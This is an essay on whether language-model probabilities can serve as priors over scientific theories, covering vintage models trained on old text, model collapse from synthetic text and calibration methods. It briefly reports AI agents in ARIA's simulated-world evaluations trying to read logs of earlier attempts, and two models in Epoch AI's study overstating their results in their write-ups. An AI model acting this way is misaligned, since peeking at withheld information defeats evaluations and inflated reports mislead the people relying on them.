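The largest of the models trained on historical text is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including scientific journals and patents (*Introducing talkie*). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens (*A Language Model from 1913*). Their paper also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians in Zurich and Cologne trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to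 1946. The training text of a smaller model, *GPT-1905*, stops just before special relativity. It covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, so the model is close to ideal for studying the ether question.

Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. An early version of talkie contained information about Roosevelt's New Deal, and the released version contains some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, even though Levine and colleagues had filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases. Luo and colleagues traced one leak to library records that date a journal by the year it started, which could let in later volumes of journals founded before 1913. TypewriterLM gave answers about the 1918 foundation of Czechoslovakia and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

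The leakage test used questions about 1,744 historical events. The table counts an answer as right if it shows real knowledge of the event, even if the year is wrong.

| Chat version of model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low figures on the right partly reflect weak memory. TypewriterLM recalls only a fifth of the events its training text should cover, so it would also miss most of the events that leaked. If each model recalls both kinds of event equally well, about 3% of the later events leaked into TypewriterLM's training text and about 2% into talkie's. Leaked events probably appear in fewer documents, which would make them harder to recall and the true shares higher.

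Another check is whether text about later events is more surprising to a model. It is in both studies, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, gives reasons to doubt this check. Surprise rose gradually and began to rise before the cutoff, because the court chronicles that dominate the later training text end in 1820. It also rose for models of older text whose training didn't stop at 1840. A rise in surprise can't rule out that a few later books leaked into the training text, and a few books on relativity would spoil the experiment.

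*AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article drawing on a *Nature* feature, reports on Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla's pre-1900 model. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it mostly failed, and it tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics without following the argument. Levine and colleagues ask whether a model trained on data up to 1911 could find general relativity, a question they credit to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but they report no attempt.

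These failures are little evidence about priors, because the models are weak. On a multiple-choice test of grade-school science, the GPT-1900 base model in Luo and colleagues' comparison scored 37%, talkie 56%, and a modern model with 4 billion parameters 77%. A model that fails school science won't find relativity, whatever its prior. The one near-success is also hard to credit fully, because the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* discloses that the standard base model was trained on some post-1900 data, and Luo and colleagues note that GPT-1900's instruction training used answers written by modern models.

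A fairer test of the prior would have the model rank theories rather than discover them. Someone could give GPT-1905 or talkie a true later theory alongside several false ones that people of the time took equally seriously, and measure the differences in their probabilities in bits. For talkie, a good pair would be continental drift and sunken land bridges. The candidates should be written in the prose of the period, because an old model could give a theory a lower probability for its modern phrasing. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found the reverse problem in modern models, which can score below chance on long period answers because the modern-sounding choice is more probable as text.

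*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding evaluation, in which an expert committee picks a past breakthrough and gives the system everything known before it and nothing after. Withholding later information requires safeguards even in simulated worlds. When ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, asked AI agents to work out the rules of such worlds, some tried to read the logs of earlier attempts.

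### Zahavy's argument that models cannot make the leap

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doesn't think a cleaner or larger vintage model would help. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) separates three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds general rules in many examples, deduction draws out what given premises imply, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy grants that models are good at induction and improving quickly at deduction. He thinks a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, but couldn't have come up with the assumptions itself.

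Zahavy argues that learning systems improve by reducing error, and in 1907 Newton's theory left hardly any error to reduce. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, and astronomers had proposed a hidden planet, Vulcan, to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A system that sought the shortest account of the data would have kept Newton's theory and added Vulcan. Einstein got further by imagining what someone falling off a roof would feel, and Zahavy thinks a machine would need something similar, a simulated physical world in which it can act.

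The history partly supports this, since text and data alone would have favored the patch, as the three bits from Mercury suggest. But Zahavy also says that Einstein began because Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, clashed with the field theories of electromagnetism, and he accepts that a model searching the literature could find that clash. A contradiction between two well-confirmed theories is a kind of error signal, and this one was in print. The claim that models are "structurally incapable" of the next step rests on Einstein's account of his own thinking, which shows how he got there but not whether there is another route.

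Zahavy's better evidence is an experiment by Vafa and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on simulated planets that obey Newton's laws. As Zhang describes the result, the model produced a different wrong law of gravity for each planetary system. That model was trained on orbits and no physics texts, so it is a poor stand-in for a language model trained on a large body of text. The experiment does show that a model can predict accurately without finding the true theory.

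### A proof against the experts, and a method no model found

In October 2026 an internal Anthropic model refuted two hypotheses that specialists had treated as safe for years and that underlie much of the theory of which problems are hard. The first concerned the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. It held that no method could beat roughly n² steps for a list of n numbers by any fixed power of n. The second made the same claim about n³ steps for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which gives exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

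The gain is tiny in practice. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n², before counting any overhead. But the hypotheses rule out any such improvement, so if they are true, a valid proof of one has probability zero. The likelihood ratio is therefore infinite, and it makes no difference whether the prior was 10% or one in a trillion.

The model must have trained on a great many papers that assumed both hypotheses, yet it found the argument against them. Evidently, a model can reach a conclusion with low text probability when it can check each step. This doesn't refute Zahavy, because he limits his proposal to the physical sciences and the question was already decades old. The AI refutation in May 2026 of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős doesn't refute him either, for the same reasons. Zhang quotes the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calling that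 result a real conceptual advance, with new small-scale abstractions, though one that combined ideas already in the literature. Continental drift, by contrast, could not be settled by a proof and required measurements of the sea floor.

Some problems fall between mathematics and geology because a model can run its own experiments on them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave two models thousands of dollars of computing to invent a way of training AI systems as good as a recent human method they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Each experiment returned a score, so the models had the error signal that Zahavy says Einstein lacked. But they didn't come up with the right candidate, so the scores couldn't favor it. Two newer models did better, but they already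 knew of the method, which is the same contamination that let talkie name the United Nations.

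## What happens when the text was written by other models

A growing share of the web pages that developers collect for training language models was written by earlier models. A language-model prior depends on how often a claim appears in text, so this synthetic text can change the prior even when nobody has learned anything new.

### How rare claims thin out

The first cause is sampling loss. If a claim has probability q under a model, and someone draws M statements from that model, the chance that none of them contains the claim is

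P(claim missing) = (1 − q)^M

The table assumes that each generation of models learns the exact frequencies in 10,000 statements drawn from the one before. A claim with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from those statements. A model that learned only from them would then give the claim zero probability, so neither it nor any later model could produce the claim again.

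| Starting probability of the claim | Missing after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the time a word takes to disappear grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original text.

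Sampling loss doesn't change a claim's expected share, so it doesn't favor popular claims on average. Some rare claims vanish and others become more common by chance.

The second cause, sharpening, does favor popular claims. Sampling at a temperature T below 1 raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.7, odds of 99 to 1 become about 700 to 1, and drawing more samples doesn't correct this. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that common ways of generating text favor probable strings, so even a perfect model's output would over-represent them. Instruction tuning, which often makes a model's output less varied, can have a similar effect at any temperature.

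### The 2024 experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small open model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages from those articles. They then trained a new copy on the continuations alone, and repeated this for nine generations. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text was 34 after training on the real articles, and rose by 20 to 28 points after training on generated text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When they mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

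The design combined strong forms of both causes. Each model learned only from its predecessor's output, and the researchers generated that output with beam search, which keeps the few most probable continuations at each step and so sharpens the distribution heavily. Successive generations produced more text to which the original model assigned very high probability, but also some that the original model would never have produced, because errors built up from one generation to the next.

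Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that the text already on the internet remains available after a model is trained. They trained small language models from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, and had each model write the same amount of new text for training the next one. When the new stories replaced the old, the error on held-out stories rose with each generation, faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed the same or fell.

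They also proved a version of this for linear regression. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the training set and contribute 1/i² as much error:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The extra error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first model, however many rounds follow.

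A bound on average error does little to protect an unpopular theory. Suppose the odds in the original text are 99 to 1 against the bacterial theory of ulcers, each model writes as much text as the original collection at a temperature of 0.7, and the next model learns the frequencies in that text exactly.

| Rounds of synthetic text | Odds against, old text replaced | Odds against, old text kept |
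|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 1 | 700 to 1 | 170 to 1 |
| 2 | 12,000 to 1 | 250 to 1 |
| 3 | 660,000 to 1 | 320 to 1 |
| 5 | 750 billion to 1 | 470 to 1 |

Keeping the old text limits the theory's loss to about two bits after five rounds, which one study favoring the theory 4 to 1 could offset. Replacing the old text raises the loss to about 33 bits. But the two-bit loss would barely show in a test of average error, because real text on the subject becomes only about 0.01 bits per statement harder to predict.

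There are signs of the same problem in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiments. In a test on pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when they kept all the data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Their language experiment couldn't show whether anything that only humans write had disappeared, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories.

### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

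Much of the argument since then has been about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to the loss of all variety. In one experiment, a face generator's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because the error had stopped growing. At the end of 2025 the field still had no general definition, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025).

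Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the accumulation paper, think developers can easily avoid the catastrophic versions of model collapse. In the simple sampling model, the expected number of generations until only one statement remains is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy. With a quadrillion tokens of public text, that would take trillions of generations. They still expect some rare content to disappear, but can't tell how much or how fast.

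For a prior over theories, the time until everything is gone hardly matters, because rare claims can disappear first. In the table of sampling losses, a claim with about ten copies in the training text has an 18% chance of vanishing within ten generations, and a larger dataset helps only if it contains more copies of that claim. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts a better measure, the chance that a model's coverage of a rare group falls below a chosen fraction within a limited number of rounds.

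### How much synthetic text is too much

Studies have found very different effects. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Strong Model Collapse* that, for a regression problem, enlarging the training set can stop improving the result if as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. This is plausible if the synthetic data contains a consistent error, because collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't dilute that error.

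*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports training over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters and finds that some synthetic text helps. At large data budgets, a mixture of one-third web pages rephrased by a model and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same error as ordinary pages alone with 5 to 10 times less training. Textbook-style chapters that a model wrote from a list of topics were riskier. A mixture with one-third of these chapters eventually beat web text alone, but a mixture with two-thirds did worse.

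The difference may be that a rephrased page keeps its original author's claims, while a generated textbook contains claims to which its model assigns high probability. If so, generated textbooks would distort a prior more than rephrased pages, but Kang and colleagues measured average error rather than the probabilities of particular claims. They also ran only one generation of training. Their baseline was unfiltered web pages, so some of the gain from rephrasing may come from tidier text.

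Averages can also hide uneven damage. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems. The model improved at skills it already had and got worse at those it was weak in. If the same happens with theories, popular ones would gain probability at the expense of the rest.

Developers can filter out synthetic text only if they can recognize it. *ForTIFAI* suggests using a model's unusually high confidence in its own output as a sign. A filter like that might also remove human text that repeats familiar ideas, which would tilt the prior in the other direction. Filters can also miss synthetic text. One widely used detector caught only 15% of it in a benchmark of several languages other than English, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues,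 2026). The leading developers already have large collections of text from before late 2022, which contains almost no synthetic text but also none of the science since then.

### How much text models write now

Visokay and colleagues have the best current estimate of how much of the web contains AI text. They ran detectors on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages and corrected for missed machine text and false alarms. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

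| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most widely linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least linked sites | 27.5% |

These figures include pages that AI only edited, so they overstate how much of the web's content models invented. The low share on university sites is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to use a model's probabilities as a prior over scientific theories, though a developer's training data can differ a lot from the web as a whole.

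The clearest sign of model-written text in science is the growing number of papers. The preprint server arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026). On October 1, 2026, it began limiting each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

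Between September 2016 and September 2024, monthly submissions grew by about 10% a year. If that had continued, there would have been about 25,000 in September 2026, so roughly 39% of the actual submissions are above the old trend. That isn't an estimate of the share written with AI, because many of the other 61% probably had help from a model too, and some of the extra papers may report careful research that AI tools only made faster.

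### A prior that feeds on its own output

Suppose a model gives the stress theory of ulcers a higher probability than the bacterial theory, and people use that model to write health pages. Most of the pages will attribute ulcers to stress, but they add no new evidence. The next model trains on them and gives the stress theory an even higher probability. A developer who sees both models favor the stress theory could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

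Machine-written text counts as evidence when it reports something new, as it sometimes does. The AI proof against the 3SUM hypothesis is strong evidence, and so is an honest report of an experiment that an AI system ran. Removing all synthetic text would discard these along with the text that only repeats earlier claims.

Training models on text written by other models could correct some errors. Chat models repeat fewer popular myths than the web does, so their output may make folk beliefs less common in later training text. Training on this text would also entrench mistakes that experts share, because chat models give those answers most confidently.

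All of this is a prediction, because the collapse experiments measured error on text, images or school mathematics, not the odds between rival theories. A researcher could test it by training one small model on a text collection and another on the same collection with a quarter of the pages replaced by model-written pages on the same subjects. The difference in the two models' log-odds for a list of theory pairs would show how strong the feedback is. If the list included theories that were unpopular but turned out to be true, the test would also show how much the feedback lowers the odds of true theories.

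### Whether research topics are narrowing

Scientists' choices could also create feedback. If they ask models what to study, the hypotheses the models rate as likely will get more experiments as well as more mentions. Those experiments would provide real evidence, but mostly about ideas that already had high priors.

There is some evidence that research narrows when scientists use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) used a language model trained on scientific papers to place articles on a map where similar work lies close together. Research that used AI covered a median of 4.63% less of this map than other research, and the gap appeared in all six disciplines studied. The scientists who used AI also gained more reach and impact, so each had a reason to keep using it even as the field's range shrank.

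The study is observational. Scientists may turn to AI mainly for topics with plenty of data, and those topics may be close together anyway. A topic's original impact and funding priority had almost no relation to AI adoption, which rules out some explanations but not this one. The study also covers AI tools in general, so it can't show that language models' estimates of plausibility caused the narrowing.

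Some researchers predict a broader "knowledge collapse", in which the range of ideas across society keeps narrowing. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* argues that using many different models would help. This would help with priors only if the models made different errors, and in Zou and Liu's regression tests they mostly didn't.

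## Correcting a language-model prior

A prior distorted by popularity, post-training or machine-written text still contains useful information, so it may be worth correcting. Some corrections adjust the model's probabilities arithmetically, and others change its prompt or training data.

### Tempering

The simplest repair raises every probability to a power λ between 0 and 1 and rescales:

P_tempered(h) = P(h)^λ / Σ P(h′)^λ

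This multiplies the gap in bits between any two theories by λ. With λ = 1/2, odds of 1,000 to 1 against the bacterial theory of ulcers become about 32 to 1, so it would take three studies that each favor the theory 4 to 1 to put it ahead, instead of five. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) uses the same formula to describe how a preference for common words affects a model's next-word predictions, with an exponent that varies with the input. For theories, the builder has to choose the exponent.

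Tempering is exactly right when the distortion raised the odds to a power. If raters' taste for familiar text has squared the odds, λ = 1/2 restores them. But tempering also weakens well-founded confidence. Suppose a model's prior odds favor the bacterial theory over the comet theory by a million to one, and the results of the five studies have a likelihood of 1 under the comet theory and 1 in 4,000 under the bacterial theory. The posterior odds still favor the bacterial theory by 250 to 1. Tempering with λ = 1/2 reduces the prior odds to 1,000 to 1, and the posterior odds then favor the comet theory by 4 to 1.

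Tempering lowers a favorite's probability more severely when it has many rivals. If a favorite theory has 50% and 1,000 rivals share the rest equally, raising each probability to the power 1/2 and renormalizing cuts the favorite to 3%.

Tempering also requires probabilities. Zhang and colleagues only draw samples from their prior over English rules, because calculating the probability of a whole hypothesis is intractable. A builder can temper the sample counts, but a theory that was never sampled stays at zero. Where string probabilities are available, the builder has to add up the probabilities of each theory's wordings before tempering. In the earlier table of ulcer completions, the bacterial theory led by 2 to 1, which tempering should reduce to 1.4 to 1. Tempering each wording before adding raises the lead to 2.3 to 1, because the bacterial theory has more wordings.

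### Mixing in a flat prior

A builder can instead give a small share ε of the probability to a flat prior over all N hypotheses on the list:

P_mixed(h) = (1 − ε) × P(h) + ε / N

With 100 hypotheses and ε = 10%, every hypothesis gets a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, however low the model's own estimate. The favorite can't exceed 90.1%, so its odds over any other hypothesis are at most 901 to 1, and ten bits of evidence for the other hypothesis over the favorite are always enough to make it at least as probable. The table applies both corrections to an invented list of 100 hypotheses.

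| Hypothesis | Model's prior | Tempered, λ = 1/2 | Mixed, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite | 90% | 42% | 81% |
| Runner-up | 9% | 13% | 8% |
| Each of 97 others | 0.01% | 0.45% | 0.11% |
| Least popular | 0.0001% | 0.045% | 0.10% |

The mixture raises the probability of the least probable hypothesis more than tempering does and lowers that of the most probable one much less. But it mostly erases differences at the bottom of the list, where a hypothesis to which the model assigned 100 times the probability of another ends up about 10% more probable. The minimum probability also falls as the list grows. With a million hypotheses it is 1 in 10 million, or 23 bits below certainty, and a hypothesis missing from the list gets zero probability.

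Someone also has to choose ε. *CauTion* (2026), a method for working out which variables cause which, sets the weight on a language model by comparing its accuracy m with the accuracy s of a group of statistical algorithms, both on yes-or-no questions:

weight on the model = (m − 0.5)³ / [(m − 0.5)³ + (s − 0.5)³]

If the algorithms are right 70% of the time, a model that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 77%, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 11%. Estimating these accuracies requires questions with known answers. The mixture that Zou and Liu tested on regressions instead adjusts the weight using the new data, which works only if there are enough of them.

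### Learning a correction from settled questions

If a model gives 10% to each of 200 hypotheses and 60 of them turn out to be true, a builder can read its next 10% as 30%. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits a smooth curve of this kind to settled questions:

corrected odds = c × (model's odds)^a

Tempering sets c to 1 and a below 1. Setting a above 1 sharpens the probabilities, and changing c moves them all up or down.

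The right value of a and the direction of the correction both differ between systems. For the *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a system that predicts world events, Platt scaling worked better than the other statistical corrections, and it pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied a fixed exponent of 1.73, borrowed from earlier work, to another system's forecasts. This made them slightly less accurate and increased the inconsistency between claims and their negations by 61%.

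The largest test on scientific hypotheses is *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* by Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026). They collected hypotheses from three fields of biology, such as that a given drug raises the activity of a given gene in a given line of cancer cells. A model saw up to 16 related results and gave the probability that a held-out experiment supported the hypothesis. Claude Opus 5 ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 74% of the time. Yet their average squared errors were 0.28 and 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

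Igoe and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on half of the questions in each field and applied it to the other half. This cut the calibration error of the models they hadn't trained by a factor of 5 to 11. The ranking barely changed because the fitted curve preserves order, so a true theory that the model ranks below a false one stays below it.

Much of the original error came from the models' probabilities being too low. Low probabilities were a mistake on this benchmark, where half of the hypotheses were true by design, but they might be sensible elsewhere. Nobody knows what share of new theories is true, but if it is only one in ten, anyone who learned c from this benchmark has to divide the corrected odds by 9, a change of about three bits.

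A correction also needs a score that carries some information about whether the prediction is right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models from late 2025 and earlier to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their stated confidence, so a perfect correction would change every stated probability to about 20%. Human experts were no more accurate overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable.

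Evidence is mixed on whether a correction carries over to new material. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), Platt curves fitted on any one dataset improved results on all the others. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a correction learned on clean text achieved 63% of the possible gain when the same text was in capital letters. But in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a learned correction did worse than raw token probabilities when it was transferred between mathematics datasets.

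*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains when a builder can safely reweight settled cases to stand in for open ones. The settled cases must cover the whole range of the open ones, and cases that look alike must be equally likely to be true in both groups.

### The Logit-based Calibrated Prior

Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, used settled cases to correct the width of a prior. Their hypotheses concern the correlation between two columns of a table, a number from −1 to 1. They gave GPT-4o the names and descriptions of the columns, asked for the correlation, and read the probability of each possible answer from the tokens. They then replaced each answer r_j, which had probability p_j, with a bell curve of width σ:

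prior density at r ∝ Σ p_j × exp(−(r − r_j)² / 2σ²)

They chose σ = 0.4, which made the actual correlations in 300 settled pairs most probable, and tested the prior on 2,096 other pairs. It got the direction of the correlation right for 78.8% of them. The table compares the prior with the alternatives, with the penalties converted to bits.

| Prior | 95% intervals containing the true value | Average penalty in bits |
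|---|---|---|
| Flat from −1 to 1 | 92.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o's stated estimate and spread | 49.1% | 5.9 |
| Token probabilities, width from a standard rule | 59.9% | 2.5 |
| Token probabilities, width from settled pairs | 89.2% | 0.4 |

Without the correction, using GPT-4o's knowledge gave worse results than using none. The model gave a spread of 0.1 in 74% of cases, and when Gong and Castro Fernandez prompted it for the sample size it had assumed, the output was always 100. A spread of 0.1 is about right for the random variation in 100 observations, but it doesn't account for gaps in the model's knowledge of the subject. Gong and Castro Fernandez warn that the width has to be tuned again for a new model, prompt or task.

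One test of whether the prior relied on memory used 84 pairs whose direction GPT-4o had predicted correctly. For each pair, another model invented a world in which the relationship reversed. In one, powerful engines tend to explode, so drivers of powerful cars accelerate slowly. The prior got the reversed direction right 95.2% of the time, so it doesn't just reproduce memorized correlations. But the reversed relationships are invented, and their "true" values are the original ones with the sign changed, so the experiment can't show how well the prior does on real relationships that nobody had published before training.

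*Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested five language models on six datasets released after the models' cutoffs. Given 100 examples, the models predicted about as well as the best conventional methods. However, three of the datasets covered bike-share and bus services that had published similar data for years, so the models may have seen that earlier data in training.

A builder without settled cases could set the width from the spread of the model's answers across paraphrased prompts, as *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) does. This width will be too narrow whenever the answers share an error, as they mostly did in Zou and Liu's audit.

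### Conditioning on the source

A prompt can ask what a reliable source would write. In the earlier example, naming a microbiology journal raised the probability of "bacteria" from 2% to 40%. The size of such a shift is

bits added = log₂(odds with the source) − log₂(odds without it)

which comes to five bits, more than two 4 to 1 studies, though no one has run a study. The shift is justified only if the journal's record on similar questions is good enough.

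Models respond to sources, but not always to their reliability. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of conflicting records about fictional people, buildings and events. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. Stating a social media user's record twice was enough to reverse the preference for the government. Telling the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Further training of one small model cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), attributing an answer to human experts moved models towards it whether it was right or wrong.

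Developers can also teach a model about sources during pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training and omitted the addresses for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.2% after ordinary training. Ordinary training on 50% more text gave 37.8%. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the difference between 38.5% and 37.8% means little.

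This training makes prompts that name a source more effective. Starting the prompt with the address of a trivia site instead of the forum 4chan raised accuracy on common-sense questions from 53.6% to 60.9%. On the ordinary model, addresses chosen to suit each task changed average scores by only 0.1 points. Training with meaningless codes in place of the addresses also worked, so the benefit comes from grouping documents by source. The model learns which texts belong together without being told which groups are accurate.

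Labelling quality directly has worked less well. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up pretraining, but quality scores made no noticeable difference. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with such labels did worse on short prompts, which could be a problem here because a hypothesis is usually a single sentence.

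### Retrieving primary studies

A model that reads the studies themselves depends less on how often people repeat their conclusions. The number it then gives is

P(h | retrieved studies)

and the builder must leave those studies out of any later update, or they count twice.

Giving a model background text can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the text. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 which of two AI research ideas would work better. They showed each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model could score below 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% unaided, 38.8% with abstracts of related papers and 53.0% with summaries of the full papers. The abstracts biased it towards older ideas. In the *SciPredict* tests, expert-selected background raised accuracy by about 3 points, while background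 that the models wrote for themselves often lowered it.

Web search can also seem to improve a model's forecasts more than it does, because the model may find the published answer. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on research findings published after their cutoffs. Web search raised Claude Sonnet's score on yes-or-no questions from 0.57 to 0.67, but only to 0.58 when the search had a date limit.

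Some primary studies are also unsound. Three models tested in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) labelled well-known retracted papers as not retracted at least 82% of the time. Anyone building a prior should check a retraction database instead of asking the model.

### Training on claims that were later settled

Fine-tuning can improve the ranking as well as the scale. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on 96,000 settled hypotheses. Two of their three versions learned from the reward

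reward = 1 − (p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 or 0. If hypotheses of some kind are true 30% of the time, the average reward is highest when the model answers exactly 30%, so exaggeration doesn't pay. The best version, which learned from a related penalty, ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time and cut the squared error to 0.18.

Igoe and colleagues then left one field out of the training and tested the model on it. The model kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Its squared error in the missing field was between 0.23 and 0.30, about as bad as always answering 50%. They acknowledge that even the calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses were true in every field.

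Wen and colleagues had more success within one field. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of older AI research ideas raised its accuracy at picking the better idea from about 52% to 77% on pairs that included later work. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4%, while a majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) found that training on some parts of a study helped more with new experimental conditions than with new outcomes, which suggests that settled cases help more when they are closer to the open ones.

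### Why new theories are the hardest to correct

Each of these repairs requires choosing an exponent, a flat share, a level of trust in a journal or a set of training examples, and only settled cases can justify the choice. Such cases are scarce even for ordinary findings. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), for example, trained its predictors on the outcomes of 402 replication studies from the social and behavioral sciences.

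The shortage of settled cases is worst at low probabilities, where unpopular true theories are. Suppose a model gives 2,000 hypotheses a probability of 1 in 1,000 each. If it is calibrated, about two of them should be true, but by chance there would be none 14% of the time and five or more 5% of the time. Even with 2,000 settled cases, it would be hard to tell a good prior from one that is half or twice what it should be.

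Settled theories are also an unusual sample, because someone thought each one worth testing and had the means to do it. Someone calibrating a model in the 1920s could have used settled claims about particular rocks and fossils, but these would have been little help in judging continental drift.

### Known slants, unknown slants and the choice of "neutral"

Correcting one bias in a language-model prior can increase the total error, because the other biases remain. Suppose English-language text lowers a model's log probability that a herbal remedy works by two bits, and advertising raises it by two bits, so the errors cancel. Someone who knows only about the first bias and corrects it leaves the prior two bits too high.

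*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four debiasing methods on ten models and found side effects of this kind. The methods sometimes reduced the stereotypes they targeted, such as those about gender, but frequently worsened others or made the text less coherent. Stereotypes aren't theories, so the result is only suggestive. A direct test would correct a slant using settled claims from several subjects, then check whether the penalties also shrink in a subject left out of the correction.

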